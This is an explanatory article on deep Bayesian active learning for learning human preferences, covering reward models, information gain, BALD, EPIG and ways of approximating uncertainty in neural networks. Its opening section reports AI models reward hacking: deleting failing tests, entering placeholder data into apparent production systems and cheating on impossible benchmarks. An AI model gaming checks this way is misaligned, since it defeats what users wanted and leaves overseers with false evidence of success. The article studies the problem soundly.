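# Deep Bayesian active learning for inferring what people want

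## What must the system find out, and why are human answers scarce?

Deep Bayesian active learning is a family of machine learning methods that estimate a neural network's uncertainty about a task and select the questions whose answers should reduce it most. These methods can be used to learn human preferences. The network predicts which of two results a person would like better, and those predictions guide the training of an AI system, such as a language model (a network that produces text). Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so methods that need fewer of them are attractive. However, a system trained on those answers may still not do what people want.

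Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant to make a failing set of software tests pass. The intended goal is working code, subject to conditions the programmer would hardly think to write down, such as leaving the tests in place. An assistant that deletes the failing tests follows the instruction literally but defeats its purpose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists passing tests, user ratings and benchmark scores among the proxies on which developers train their models. It uses "reward hacking" for any strategy that scores well on the proxy without being the behaviour anyone intended.

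AI models do behave like this. *Reward Hacking*, an online overview, lists overeager actions by AI models, including deleting failing tests and entering placeholder data into what looked like live production systems. NIST, the US standards agency, cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the AI company Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading language models cheated in most cases, and the more capable models generally cheated more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, acted in unwanted ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and monitoring.

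A longer instruction can close only the loopholes its writer foresees. Inverse reward design, a separate line of work, treats the written instruction as evidence of the intended goal. The more common remedy is to show people results and let them judge.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The judgement is usually a comparison, in which a person sees two options and says which is better. The answer is called a label. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from each other, and scores drifted as the model changed and labellers got used to its new output. In synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.

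From the labels, developers train a reward model, a function that gives each response a number according to how much people are predicted to prefer it. In practice they take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove its final layer, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. To connect these numbers with labels they need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, place at the centre of the whole method. For two responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

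P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If summary A has reward 2 and summary B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person picks A. The probability is 0.5 if the rewards are equal and 0.95 if A's reward is higher by 3. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference. Comparisons can therefore show that A is better than B, but not that either is good enough.

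Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. The gradient on the reward difference is also about 2.7 times as large for B, the answer the model considered less likely.

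The reward model then stands in for the labeller. The system under training, which researchers call the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million such rounds on the strength of at most 60,000 human labels, so each label had to support more than thirty automatic judgements. A mistake in the reward model therefore spreads a long way. To limit the damage, developers subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from the model it started as:

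adjusted reward = r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy produces response y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, a response that training has made a hundred times more likely has about 0.23 subtracted from its reward. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, the policy produced meaningless strings of repeated words that scored highly.

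The penalty has to be strong enough to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) optimised a range of policies against the same reward model to increasing degrees and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Past a certain point, they got worse while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

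A newer method, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy to the comparisons in one stage, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues show that it still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward implicit in the ratio of π to π₀. This simplifies training, but people still have to supply the labels.

### Choosing questions under uncertainty

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples people label, whereas ordinarily people label a random sample. The learner may choose from a pool, which is a fixed set of unlabelled comparisons, or generate new questions. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, prefer a pool because researchers can then run experiments on answers that real people have already given, whereas they usually have to simulate people's answers to new questions. Gleave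 and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, point out that using a pool may understate the benefit of active learning, since a new pair of summaries could be more informative than any pair in the pool. In either case, an acquisition rule picks the next question or batch of questions.

To choose well, the learner needs to keep track of what it is still uncertain about. Suppose a person is comparing summaries and there are only two candidate models of what they reward, one favoring thorough coverage and the other brevity. Before any answer arrives, the learner gives each model a probability of 0.5, and this starting distribution is called the prior. The learner then shows the person a long, thorough summary and a short one. The coverage model predicts that the person will pick the long summary with probability 0.8, while the brevity model gives that choice a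 probability of 0.2.

The person picks the long one. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that the candidate gave to this answer, which yields 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for brevity, and then rescales the two to add up to 1. The result is 0.8 for coverage and 0.2 for brevity. This is the posterior, the probability distribution over possible reward models after the answers so far. A second comparison of the same kind with the same answer would raise the probability of coverage to 0.94.

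Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. In the example, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72 after the first answer and to 0.32 after the second. If the second answer had gone the other way, the entropy would have returned to 1 bit. Because a single answer can raise the entropy, acquisition rules use the expected reduction, or information gain.

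The example also shows the difference between two kinds of uncertainty that can produce the same prediction. Before the first answer, the learner's overall prediction for the long summary was 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. This uncertainty comes from not yet knowing which candidate is right. It is called epistemic uncertainty, and further answers can reduce it. Now suppose a different question compares two summaries so alike that both candidates predict 0.5. The overall prediction is again 0.5, but the person's answer will not favour one candidate over the other. This uncertainty is answer noise, which the technical literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, and further data does not remove it.

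A single reward model cannot tell these questions apart, because it outputs 0.5 for both. The "Bayesian" part of the method solves this by keeping many plausible reward models and looking at where they disagree. The "deep" part replaces the two hand-written candidates with large neural networks that take the text itself as input and can represent far subtler preferences than a taste for long summaries. It also makes the arithmetic much harder. Updating two candidates took one multiplication each, but a network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and every setting of them is a candidate. Melo and colleagues call exact inference over such a space intractable. They approximate the posterior with an ensemble of several models trained on the same task, and use the models' disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

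### What answers cost

Gleave and Irving measure the effort of collecting answers in working time. At five minutes per comparison, 100,000 comparisons take about 8,300 hours, or just over four years for one person working 40 hours a week without holidays. The five-minute figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons and reported thousands of labeller hours for their training set. At five minutes each, the whole dataset would take about 5,400 hours.

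The later answers in a large dataset also improve a model less than the early ones. When Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%. At that rate, the last 32,000 comparisons add no more accuracy than going from 8,000 to 16,000 did. But the number of answers needed varies greatly between tasks. Ziegler and colleagues needed about 5,000 labels to train a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred its writing to the untuned model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and a model trained on four times as many labels did hardly any better.

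The answers are also unreliable. Melo and colleagues put agreement between labellers in such datasets at 60% to 75%, where coin tosses would give 50%. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every labeller had the same chance of picking the better summary on every question, 72% agreement would mean each was right about 83% of the time. A majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the price, and the team usually preferred to buy single labels for new comparisons.

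Some of the disagreement has little to do with taste. Researchers on the same project agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time, depending on how hard the comparisons were, but about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed. Discussion can talk people into agreeing, but part of what a reward model would treat as noise in the answers is probably due to haste or different readings of the task. Better instructions might remove that part, while more labels of the same quality would not.

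Hasty answers can train a model to do something other than the intended task. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 labels, each the choice of the best among four summaries, to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and did the same for news articles. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people 96% of the time for the posts and 84% for the news. However, the models had mostly stopped summarising. The one for posts copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time, and the one for news 98% of the time. Gleave and Irving describe this as copying the initial sentences, which is slightly too simple, because the models had learned to skip greetings and other preamble. But labellers did prefer a trivial program that copied the first three sentences of every text to both models.

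Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that they told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of the system's summaries of posts and 30 of news, 26 and 29 respectively made only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. This explains the copying but hardly explains why people preferred it to a good human summary. The second explanation is that labellers worked fast, and checking whether a summary is a copy is a quick way to check whether it is true. The system needed labels at short notice during training, which made poor work hard to catch in time. On the Reddit task, labellers agreed with the researchers on the best of four summaries 46% of the time according to the paper's main text and 38% according to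 its appendix. Guessing would give 25%, and the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

More answers of this kind did not reliably help. On the Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, although the 60,000-label model easily beat the one trained on 15,000. The researchers attributed the odd ordering to noise and named data quality as the limiting factor.

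Stiennon and colleagues then moved to offline training, collecting labels in large batches between training runs. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Labellers also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. This time the researchers checked that the labellers shared their idea of a good summary. On a test subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, as often as the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the resulting models' summaries to the human-written ones, even after a correction for length.

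We can't credit all of this to careful answers, since the second project also used larger language models. It also used about as many answers as the first. Weak labels were still useful: when the team removed low-confidence answers, or those from less reliable labellers, the reward model got no better and often got worse. The case for fewer and better answers is an inference from the two projects. Gleave and Irving draw the same inference when they argue that needing fewer comparisons would let developers collect higher-quality ones. Choosing comparisons more cleverly would probably not have fixed the first project by itself, because the labellers would still have rewarded copying, and a learner that needed fewer answers would have learned to copy sooner.

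## How is the value of a question measured?

Statisticians used information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer, long before deep learning. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1956 to judge an experiment by the information it was expected to provide. In 1992 David MacKay suggested that a learner could use the same quantity to choose its own training data. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) popularised it as Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, and already covered preferences. In 2017 Yarin Gal and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks.

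### The formula

Written out directly, the gain from a question is

gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)].

Here θ is the unknown reward model, y is the person's answer, and H is entropy. E is an average over the possible answers, weighted by the learner's current probability for each one.

Calculating the gain this way takes a lot of computation. The learner has to work out a new posterior for every possible answer to every question, so choosing one comparison from a pool of 10,000 would take 20,000 updates. It then has to estimate the entropy of each posterior, which is hard when a reward model has many adjustable numbers.

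Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems by turning the formula round. The combined uncertainty about the reward model and the answer is the same whichever of the two the learner finds out first:

H(θ) + E[H(y | θ)] = H(y) + E[H(θ | y)].

Moving one term from each side to the other gives

gain = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)].

This version contains only entropies of answers, and the answer to a comparison has just two possible values. The first term is the entropy of the candidate models' average prediction. It is high when that prediction gives the two options similar probabilities of being picked. The second term is the average entropy of the models' individual predictions. It measures answer noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the right reward model were known. Subtracting it from the first term leaves the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between the models.

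The two versions agree on the earlier example of coverage and brevity. Either answer to the first comparison would have reduced the entropy by 0.28 bits. The average prediction was 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and the individual predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 each have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the difference is also 0.28 bits.

In this example, a learner has four equally likely reward models and three pairs of summaries to ask about. The second column shows each model's probability that the person prefers the first summary.

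| Pair | Four predictions | Average prediction | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Asking about pair A or pair C gains nothing. For pair A, every model gives each summary a 50% chance of being picked. For pair C, the models all make the same prediction, so even a surprising answer would be equally strong evidence against all four. The models disagree only about pair B. If the person picks the first summary, the two models that predicted this rise from a probability of 0.25 to 0.475 each, and the other two fall to 0.025 each.

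A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the question whose average prediction is closest to 0.5. It would rule out pair C but could not distinguish A from B. A learner using it may keep asking about pairs on which people are evenly divided. Houlsby and colleagues tested a version of this rule on artificial data with a block of noisy examples on the boundary between two classes, and it performed poorly. On many of their real datasets it did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Human preferences are much noisier, so subtracting the noise should matter more when learning them.

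Counting votes among the models has a similar weakness. If two models predict 0.51 and two predict 0.49, the vote is tied, as it is for pair B, but the information gain is only 0.0003 bits.

Houlsby and colleagues apply BALD to preferences by treating a comparison as a yes-or-no classification of a pair. They assume that each item has a hidden value, and that the person perceives both values with random error and picks whichever item seems better. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in value, though the curve relating the two has a slightly different shape. They represent the hidden values with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that includes a measure of uncertainty in its predictions. Later work uses a neural network instead.

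In experiments, BALD did significantly better than random selection in both classification and preference learning. It sometimes did badly on the first few questions, probably because the model overfitted when it had very little data, and the researchers suggest choosing those questions at random. They made the three preference datasets by converting numerical datasets into comparisons, so the results show that BALD works on comparisons but not how well it works with real people's answers.

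BALD also looks only one question ahead. Finding the best whole set of questions is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient general method, but Houlsby and colleagues cite proofs that the one-step rule can come close to the best possible result. The rule works less well when a learner picks many questions at once, because the highest-scoring ones may be near-duplicates.

### How many answers a good choice saves

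Suppose a person has one of 1,024 equally likely goals. The learner starts with log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty, and the answer to a comparison can supply at most 1 bit. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) points out that this is why learning from comparisons tends to take many of them.

If every question splits the remaining goals in half and people never make mistakes, 10 answers identify the goal. If every question splits the goals 90 to 10, the expected gain drops to 0.47 bits, because most answers rule out only the smaller group. The learner then needs about 21 answers on average.

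Mistakes make every answer less valuable. If people answer correctly 75% of the time, a question that splits the goals in half yields at most 0.19 bits, and the learner needs about 53 answers. With a 90/10 split, the yield falls to 0.07 bits and the learner needs about 143 answers. Asking questions that split the goals evenly instead of 90/10 therefore reduces the number of answers needed by about 90, compared with about 11 when people are always right. The figures for 75% accuracy are rough minimums, because the learner never becomes completely certain when answers can be wrong.

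The rarer the good questions are, the more questions a learner saves by choosing them instead of asking at random. Suppose the 1,024 goals are maximum lengths for a summary, from 1 to 1,024 words, and each question asks whether a summary of a certain length is too long. A learner that chooses its questions can always ask about the middle of the remaining range. Random questions also make quick progress at first, but once only two neighbouring lengths remain, just one of the 1,023 useful questions can separate them. But if every question in the pool split the goals in half independently of the others, random selection would do almost as well as careful choice.

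### Variance and near-ties

Many developers use a simpler measure of disagreement than information gain. They ask the question on which the models' predictions have the highest variance. Zhou and Biyik describe this as the most common acquisition rule based on uncertainty, particularly for neural networks.

When applied to predicted probabilities, the rule correctly picks pair B from the table, because the variance is 0.20 for that pair and zero for the other two. But it can choose the less informative question in other cases. Suppose two equally likely models predict 0.4 and 0.6 for one comparison, and 0.85 and 0.99 for another. The first comparison has twice the variance (0.01 against 0.005) but half the information gain (0.03 bits against 0.06). The second is more informative because an unexpected answer to it is 15 times as likely under one model as under the other, so that answer would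 nearly settle which model is right.

Zhou and Biyik compared information gain with variance and with plain entropy, using five ways of approximating the posterior over neural networks. The learner could ask for 60 computer-generated answers in each of 12 simulated control tasks. Information gain was the only rule that let the learner match or beat random selection with all five approximations. Its benefit was clear for an ensemble, but for the method that Zhou and Biyik propose, it was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.077).

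When the models differ only slightly, a single approximation connects these rules. Let p be the Bradley-Terry probability at the average reward difference for a pair. Then

gain ≈ ½ × p(1 − p) × variance of the reward difference.

The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The derivation has two steps:

1. The entropy of the average prediction exceeds the average entropy by about the variance of the predicted probability, divided by 2p(1 − p).
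2. A small change in the reward difference changes the predicted probability by p(1 − p) times as much. The variance of the probability is therefore p²(1 − p)² times the variance of the reward difference.

Putting the second expression into the first cancels one factor of p(1 − p) and leaves the formula.

Near-ties are attractive because the factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when two options have equal reward. It falls to 0.045 when their rewards differ by 3. If the models' estimates of the reward difference have a standard deviation of 0.5, a question yields about 0.045 bits of information when the estimates centre on a tie, but only 0.008 bits when they centre on a difference of 3.

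But asking about a near-tie helps only if the models disagree about it. If their estimates centre on a tie with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gain is about 0.002 bits, less than for the lopsided pair. In pair A, the models agree completely that the options are tied, so the gain is zero. The approximation breaks down when disagreement is large. For pair B, it gives 1.6 bits, which is more than the answer to a comparison can supply.

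Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, have developed a rule that favours near-ties only while they remain uncertain. Their aim is to predict correctly which option people prefer in every pair, and they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each pair, the learner keeps an estimate of the reward difference and a margin of error. It then asks about the pair with the highest value of

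margin of error − |estimated reward difference|.

If the estimated difference is 2 and the margin of error is 1.5, the score is −0.5. The exact difference is still quite uncertain, but the learner can already be confident which option is better. If the estimate is 0.1 and the margin is 0.4, the score is 0.3 and the learner asks about that pair. Once the margin shrinks below 0.1, the score turns negative and the learner moves on to other pairs. Uncertainty sampling uses only the estimate, so it might keep asking about the same pair.

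Zhao and Jun calculate how many fewer answers their rule needs in a simple case with d unrelated comparisons. The reward difference is 1 in all of them except the last, where it is a small number ε. A rule based only on the margin of error spreads its questions almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 answers versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

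They prove a general upper bound on the number of answers a second, more elaborate algorithm needs to get every pair right with a chosen probability. Unlike earlier guarantees for this problem, the bound depends on how hard the particular comparisons are. If the reward differences are not too large, its main term is, ignoring logarithmic factors, within a constant factor of the fewest answers any equally reliable method could use. The proof assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that no pair is exactly tied.

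The simpler rule also did well on real preferences. Zhao and Jun tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had compared AI responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a final scoring layer, asking for 50 answers at a time. When their rule chose the questions, the model predicted the remaining preferences more accurately than when questions were chosen at random or by any of four other methods. One of these methods was D-optimal design, a classical statistical rule. For a reward of this kind, it ranks questions by the product of p(1 − p) and variance, just as the approximation above does. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up. This pattern makes sense if the learner is uncertain about most things at first and later has mostly close calls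 left.

This approach counts every wrongly ordered pair as an equally serious error. If two options differ in reward by 0.01, people choose the better one only 50.25% of the time, and the learner needs on the order of 10,000 answers to identify it. Yet a developer would usually lose very little by getting such a pair wrong.

### Learning only what matters

BALD can also choose questions whose answers hardly matter, because it values all information about the reward model equally. Suppose the four reward models represent two unrelated preferences, whether a person likes long or short summaries and whether they like poems that rhyme. A comparison of summaries and a comparison of poems could each split the models two against two, like pair B, and each would then yield 0.71 bits. But if the system will only write summaries, the answer about poems is useless.

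Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore measure information about predictions. Their criterion, expected predictive information gain or EPIG, starts from the questions the model will have to predict answers to. It draws one of these at random and measures how much the answer to the present question should reduce uncertainty about it:

EPIG = average over target questions of (H(y\*) − E[H(y\* | y)]).

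Here y is the answer to the question the learner might ask, and y\* is the answer to the target question. In the example, the comparison of poems scores zero. The comparison of summaries scores 0.55 bits if the target questions are summary comparisons that split the models in the same way. This is lower than 0.71 because the target answer is noisy too.

In one mathematical example from the paper, information about the model's parameters grows without limit while information about the predictions of interest shrinks to zero. In an experiment with simple artificial data and a pool of 100,000 examples, BALD did far worse than random selection. It kept choosing extreme examples that had little to do with the task, and larger pools made this worse because they contained more such examples. This is a serious problem for active learning, because choosing examples should help most when the pool is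 large and varied.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also compared EPIG with BALD on images of handwritten digits. EPIG did much better when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. Its advantage was smaller when the pool matched the task. EPIG still worked well when the learner had no separate sample of target images and used the pool instead. EPIG takes more computation than BALD because the learner has to check each candidate question against many targets.

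MacKay proposed a measure similar to EPIG in 1992, for a fixed set of predictions, but few researchers adopted it. The EPIG experiments did not involve preferences. To use EPIG for a reward model, developers would need to decide which responses the model will score, and these responses change as the policy improves.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, value a question by how much it helps the learner choose a policy. They give the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Four kinds of food are within reach, but the robot has time for only a few steps, and only two routes could be the best. The robot would collect the cherry and skip the pear on either route, so it only needs to ask about the apple and the corn. That takes two questions, whereas learning the value of all the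 foods would take four.

Lindner and colleagues use Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, to find policies that could be the best. The learner draws a reward model at random from the posterior, finds the policy that would be best if that model were right, and repeats. More probable reward models are drawn more often, so how often a policy appears roughly matches its posterior probability of being the best.

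Thompson sampling can also produce comparisons directly. The learner draws two reward models, takes the response that each one scores highest, and asks the person to choose between them. This avoids questions about responses that no plausible model scores highly. However, the learner doesn't calculate how much it would learn from the answer, so it may ask about two responses that are almost equally good under both models.

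In Lindner and colleagues' method, the learner first picks the two candidate policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference. They decided against asking directly about which policy is best because that would require a probability for every possible policy and would waste answers on choosing between policies that are almost equally good.

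Lindner and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a certain point. After 20 questions, they measured each policy's regret, which is how much less reward it earned than the best policy they could find. For one robot, the regret was 2.4 with their method, 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with questions chosen for information gain about the reward. For the other, it was 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Ordinary information gain did no better than random selection here because it used questions on parts of the corridor that didn't affect the choice of policy.

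The results were less consistent on standard robot-movement tasks, where the learner received 1,400 comparisons. The method learned faster on average, but in a few tasks it did worse than random selection. It also took about 80 hours of computing time on these tasks, compared with 20 for the alternatives. In the corridor tasks, it took about 40 hours, compared with 2 or 3. The extra computation would be worthwhile if human answers were expensive enough, but these experiments used only simulated answers.

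Learning only what matters for one choice also has a drawback. In the corridor tasks, the method found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward model overall. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward model learned this way may not generalise well to other environments. This would be a bigger problem for a language model, which has to respond to many kinds of request, than for a robot in a single corridor.

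## How does a neural network represent uncertainty about what people want?

In the earlier example of coverage and brevity, Bayes' rule gave the exact probability of each of the two candidate reward models. With a neural network, every setting of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is a candidate. That is far too many for an exact calculation, so researchers approximate the posterior.

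### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

For a setting of the weights w, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | answers) = P(answers | w) × P(w) / P(answers).

The top of the fraction is as easy to calculate for one setting of the weights as it was for the coverage model. The bottom is the sum of the top over all possible settings (strictly an integral, because weights vary continuously). *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), an introduction to the subject, gives this sum as the reason the posterior is usually intractable. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 1,000 weights would have about 10³⁰¹ settings.

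The learner doesn't need the whole posterior if it can draw samples from it. It then calculates information gain from the sampled reward models, as in the earlier table, which used four. A small sample gives a rough estimate. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 70% of its true value, compared with about 14% for 100 models.

The most faithful way to draw samples is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly from one setting of the weights to another, visiting probable settings more often. Each move depends only on the ratio between two settings' probabilities, so the total that is impossible to compute cancels out. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a version of this method on fairly small image and text classifiers. A single sample can take tens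 of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 of Google's specialised chips. They intended the results as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

Even this near-exact posterior made surprisingly poor predictions when the test data differed from the training data, although it was good at detecting unfamiliar data. A reward model faces the same difficulty when a policy starts to write responses unlike any that people have compared.

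### Dropout

Developers use dropout to prevent overfitting. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. Each run of the network then uses a different random selection, called a mask, and produces a slightly different prediction. Gal and Ghahramani treat each masked network as a sample from an approximate posterior. They justify this by proving that training with dropout fits a distribution over randomly masked weights to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered version of the model that Houlsby and colleagues used.

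Leaving dropout on during prediction adds no computation to training and works on any network that was trained with dropout. The learner has to run the network many times for each prediction, but the runs can happen in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the benefit with measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii. Far beyond the training data, an ordinary network confidently predicted an implausible value. With dropout left on, the prediction was still implausible, but the spread between runs showed that it was unreliable.

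The name "deep Bayesian active learning" comes from *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017), which used dropout to estimate information gain. The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, starting with 20 labelled images and retraining it from scratch after adding each batch of 10. The network needed 335 labels to reach a 5% error rate with BALD and 835 with random selection. Two rules that, unlike BALD, don't subtract answer noise did about as well, with 355 and 295 labels, probably because people rarely disagree about which digit they see.

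Gal and colleagues also repeated the test with dropout turned off when the network chose its images. The network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Without dropout, it makes the same prediction every time for a given image, so its information gain is zero for every image.

They then tried the method on photographs of skin lesions, some of them cancerous. BALD improved the classifier faster than random selection and picked out more of the cancerous examples. After four rounds, the classifier did better than one trained on the entire pool, perhaps because BALD had avoided images with inconsistent labels. However, the scores depended heavily on which images the researchers set aside for testing, and each experiment took 20 hours because of the repeated retraining.

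Dropout's weakness is that developers set the amount of randomness themselves. Zhou and Biyik, for instance, used a dropout rate of 30% throughout their experiments, no matter how many answers the learner had received. Training can bring the masked networks' predictions closer together, but nothing ensures that their remaining disagreement matches how uncertain the learner should still be after seeing the answers. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) cites two papers that found the approximation can be very poor.

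### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, developers train several complete networks, each from different random starting weights and with the training data in a different order. Each trained network counts as one sample from the posterior. The networks should agree where people's answers in the training data make clear what they want, and differ elsewhere.

Gleave and Irving built an ensemble of reward models by copying one language model several times. They gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, then trained the whole copy on comparisons. For each copy, they randomly weighted every comparison by either 2 or 0, so each copy learned from about half of the data. This is a form of bootstrapping. If a prediction depends on only a few comparisons, copies that weren't trained on them are likely to predict something else.

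The computation required rises in proportion to the number of networks, and researchers rarely use more than ten. Melo and colleagues reduce it by training small adapters on top of a single frozen language model.

Each network in an ensemble sits near one peak of the posterior, so the ensemble leaves out the spread around each peak. Even so, Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles came closer to their reference than standard variational inference did, which typically fits a single bell curve to the posterior.

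Networks can also agree for reasons unrelated to the answers. If they all start from the same pretrained model, they may share its mistakes. Gleave and Irving suspect this happened in their experiments.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. Developers find the weights that best fit the answers and measure how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. They then replace the posterior with a bell curve that is easy to sample from. The curve is centred on the best weights, and it is narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly and wide in the others.

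Suppose the only unknown is w, the difference in reward between two summaries, and the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The person picks the first summary. The most probable value of w is now the one that satisfies

w = 1 − P(w),

where P(w) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer. The solution is 0.40. At that point, the prior contributes a curvature of 1 and the answer contributes P(1 − P), or 0.24. The variance is 1/1.24, which gives a standard deviation of 0.90. With a single unknown, the exact posterior can be computed too, and it has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.91.

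For a network with a million weights, the full curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, a trillion in all. Developers therefore simplify the table or apply the method to only part of the network. Zhou and Biyik mention work that uses small adapters to extend the method to reward models the size of language models.

The bell curve also describes just one peak. If the answers fit two very different reward models equally well, such as one that rewards length and one that rewards detail, the approximation would cover only one of them and its close variants. The learner would then underestimate the value of a question that could tell the two apart.

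### Epistemic neural networks

Osband and colleagues designed a network that represents many models at once. It takes a list of random numbers, z, as an extra input, and each z produces a different set of predictions. To draw a sample, the learner simply draws a new z. They call any network of this kind an epistemic neural network. Their own version attaches a small network, the epinet, to a large conventional one:

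output(x, z) = base(x) + learned(x, z) + prior(x, z).

The base is the conventional network. The epinet consists of the other two parts, one trainable and one with fixed random weights. The fixed part, called a prior function, supplies the initial disagreement.

Suppose people's answers imply that one response's reward is 1 higher than another's. For one value of z, the prior function adds 0.6 to the predicted difference, and for a second value it subtracts 0.6. Training adjusts the other parts to contribute 0.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so both predictions are 1. For a comparison unlike any in the training data, training doesn't require the other parts to cancel the prior function, so the two predictions can still differ by 1.2.

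Without the prior function, the network might make the same prediction for every z even where it has no data. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025), which applies these networks to chemistry, explains that training only encourages lower uncertainty near the training data, so the uncertainty elsewhere has to come from the network's design.

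Sampling takes little computation because the base runs only once for each input, however many values of z the learner tries. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Osband and colleagues added an epinet to an image classifier they had already trained. The combination had fewer parameters than two copies of the classifier, yet it outperformed an ensemble of 100 copies at joint prediction.

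Joint prediction means predicting several answers together. In the earlier table, the average prediction was 0.5 for both pair A and pair B. Suppose two people with the same preferences answer each question. For pair A, the chance that both pick the first summary is 0.25, as with two coin tosses. For pair B, it is 0.45, because the first person's answer is strong evidence about which models are right. A learner must therefore separate epistemic uncertainty from answer noise to predict pairs of answers well.

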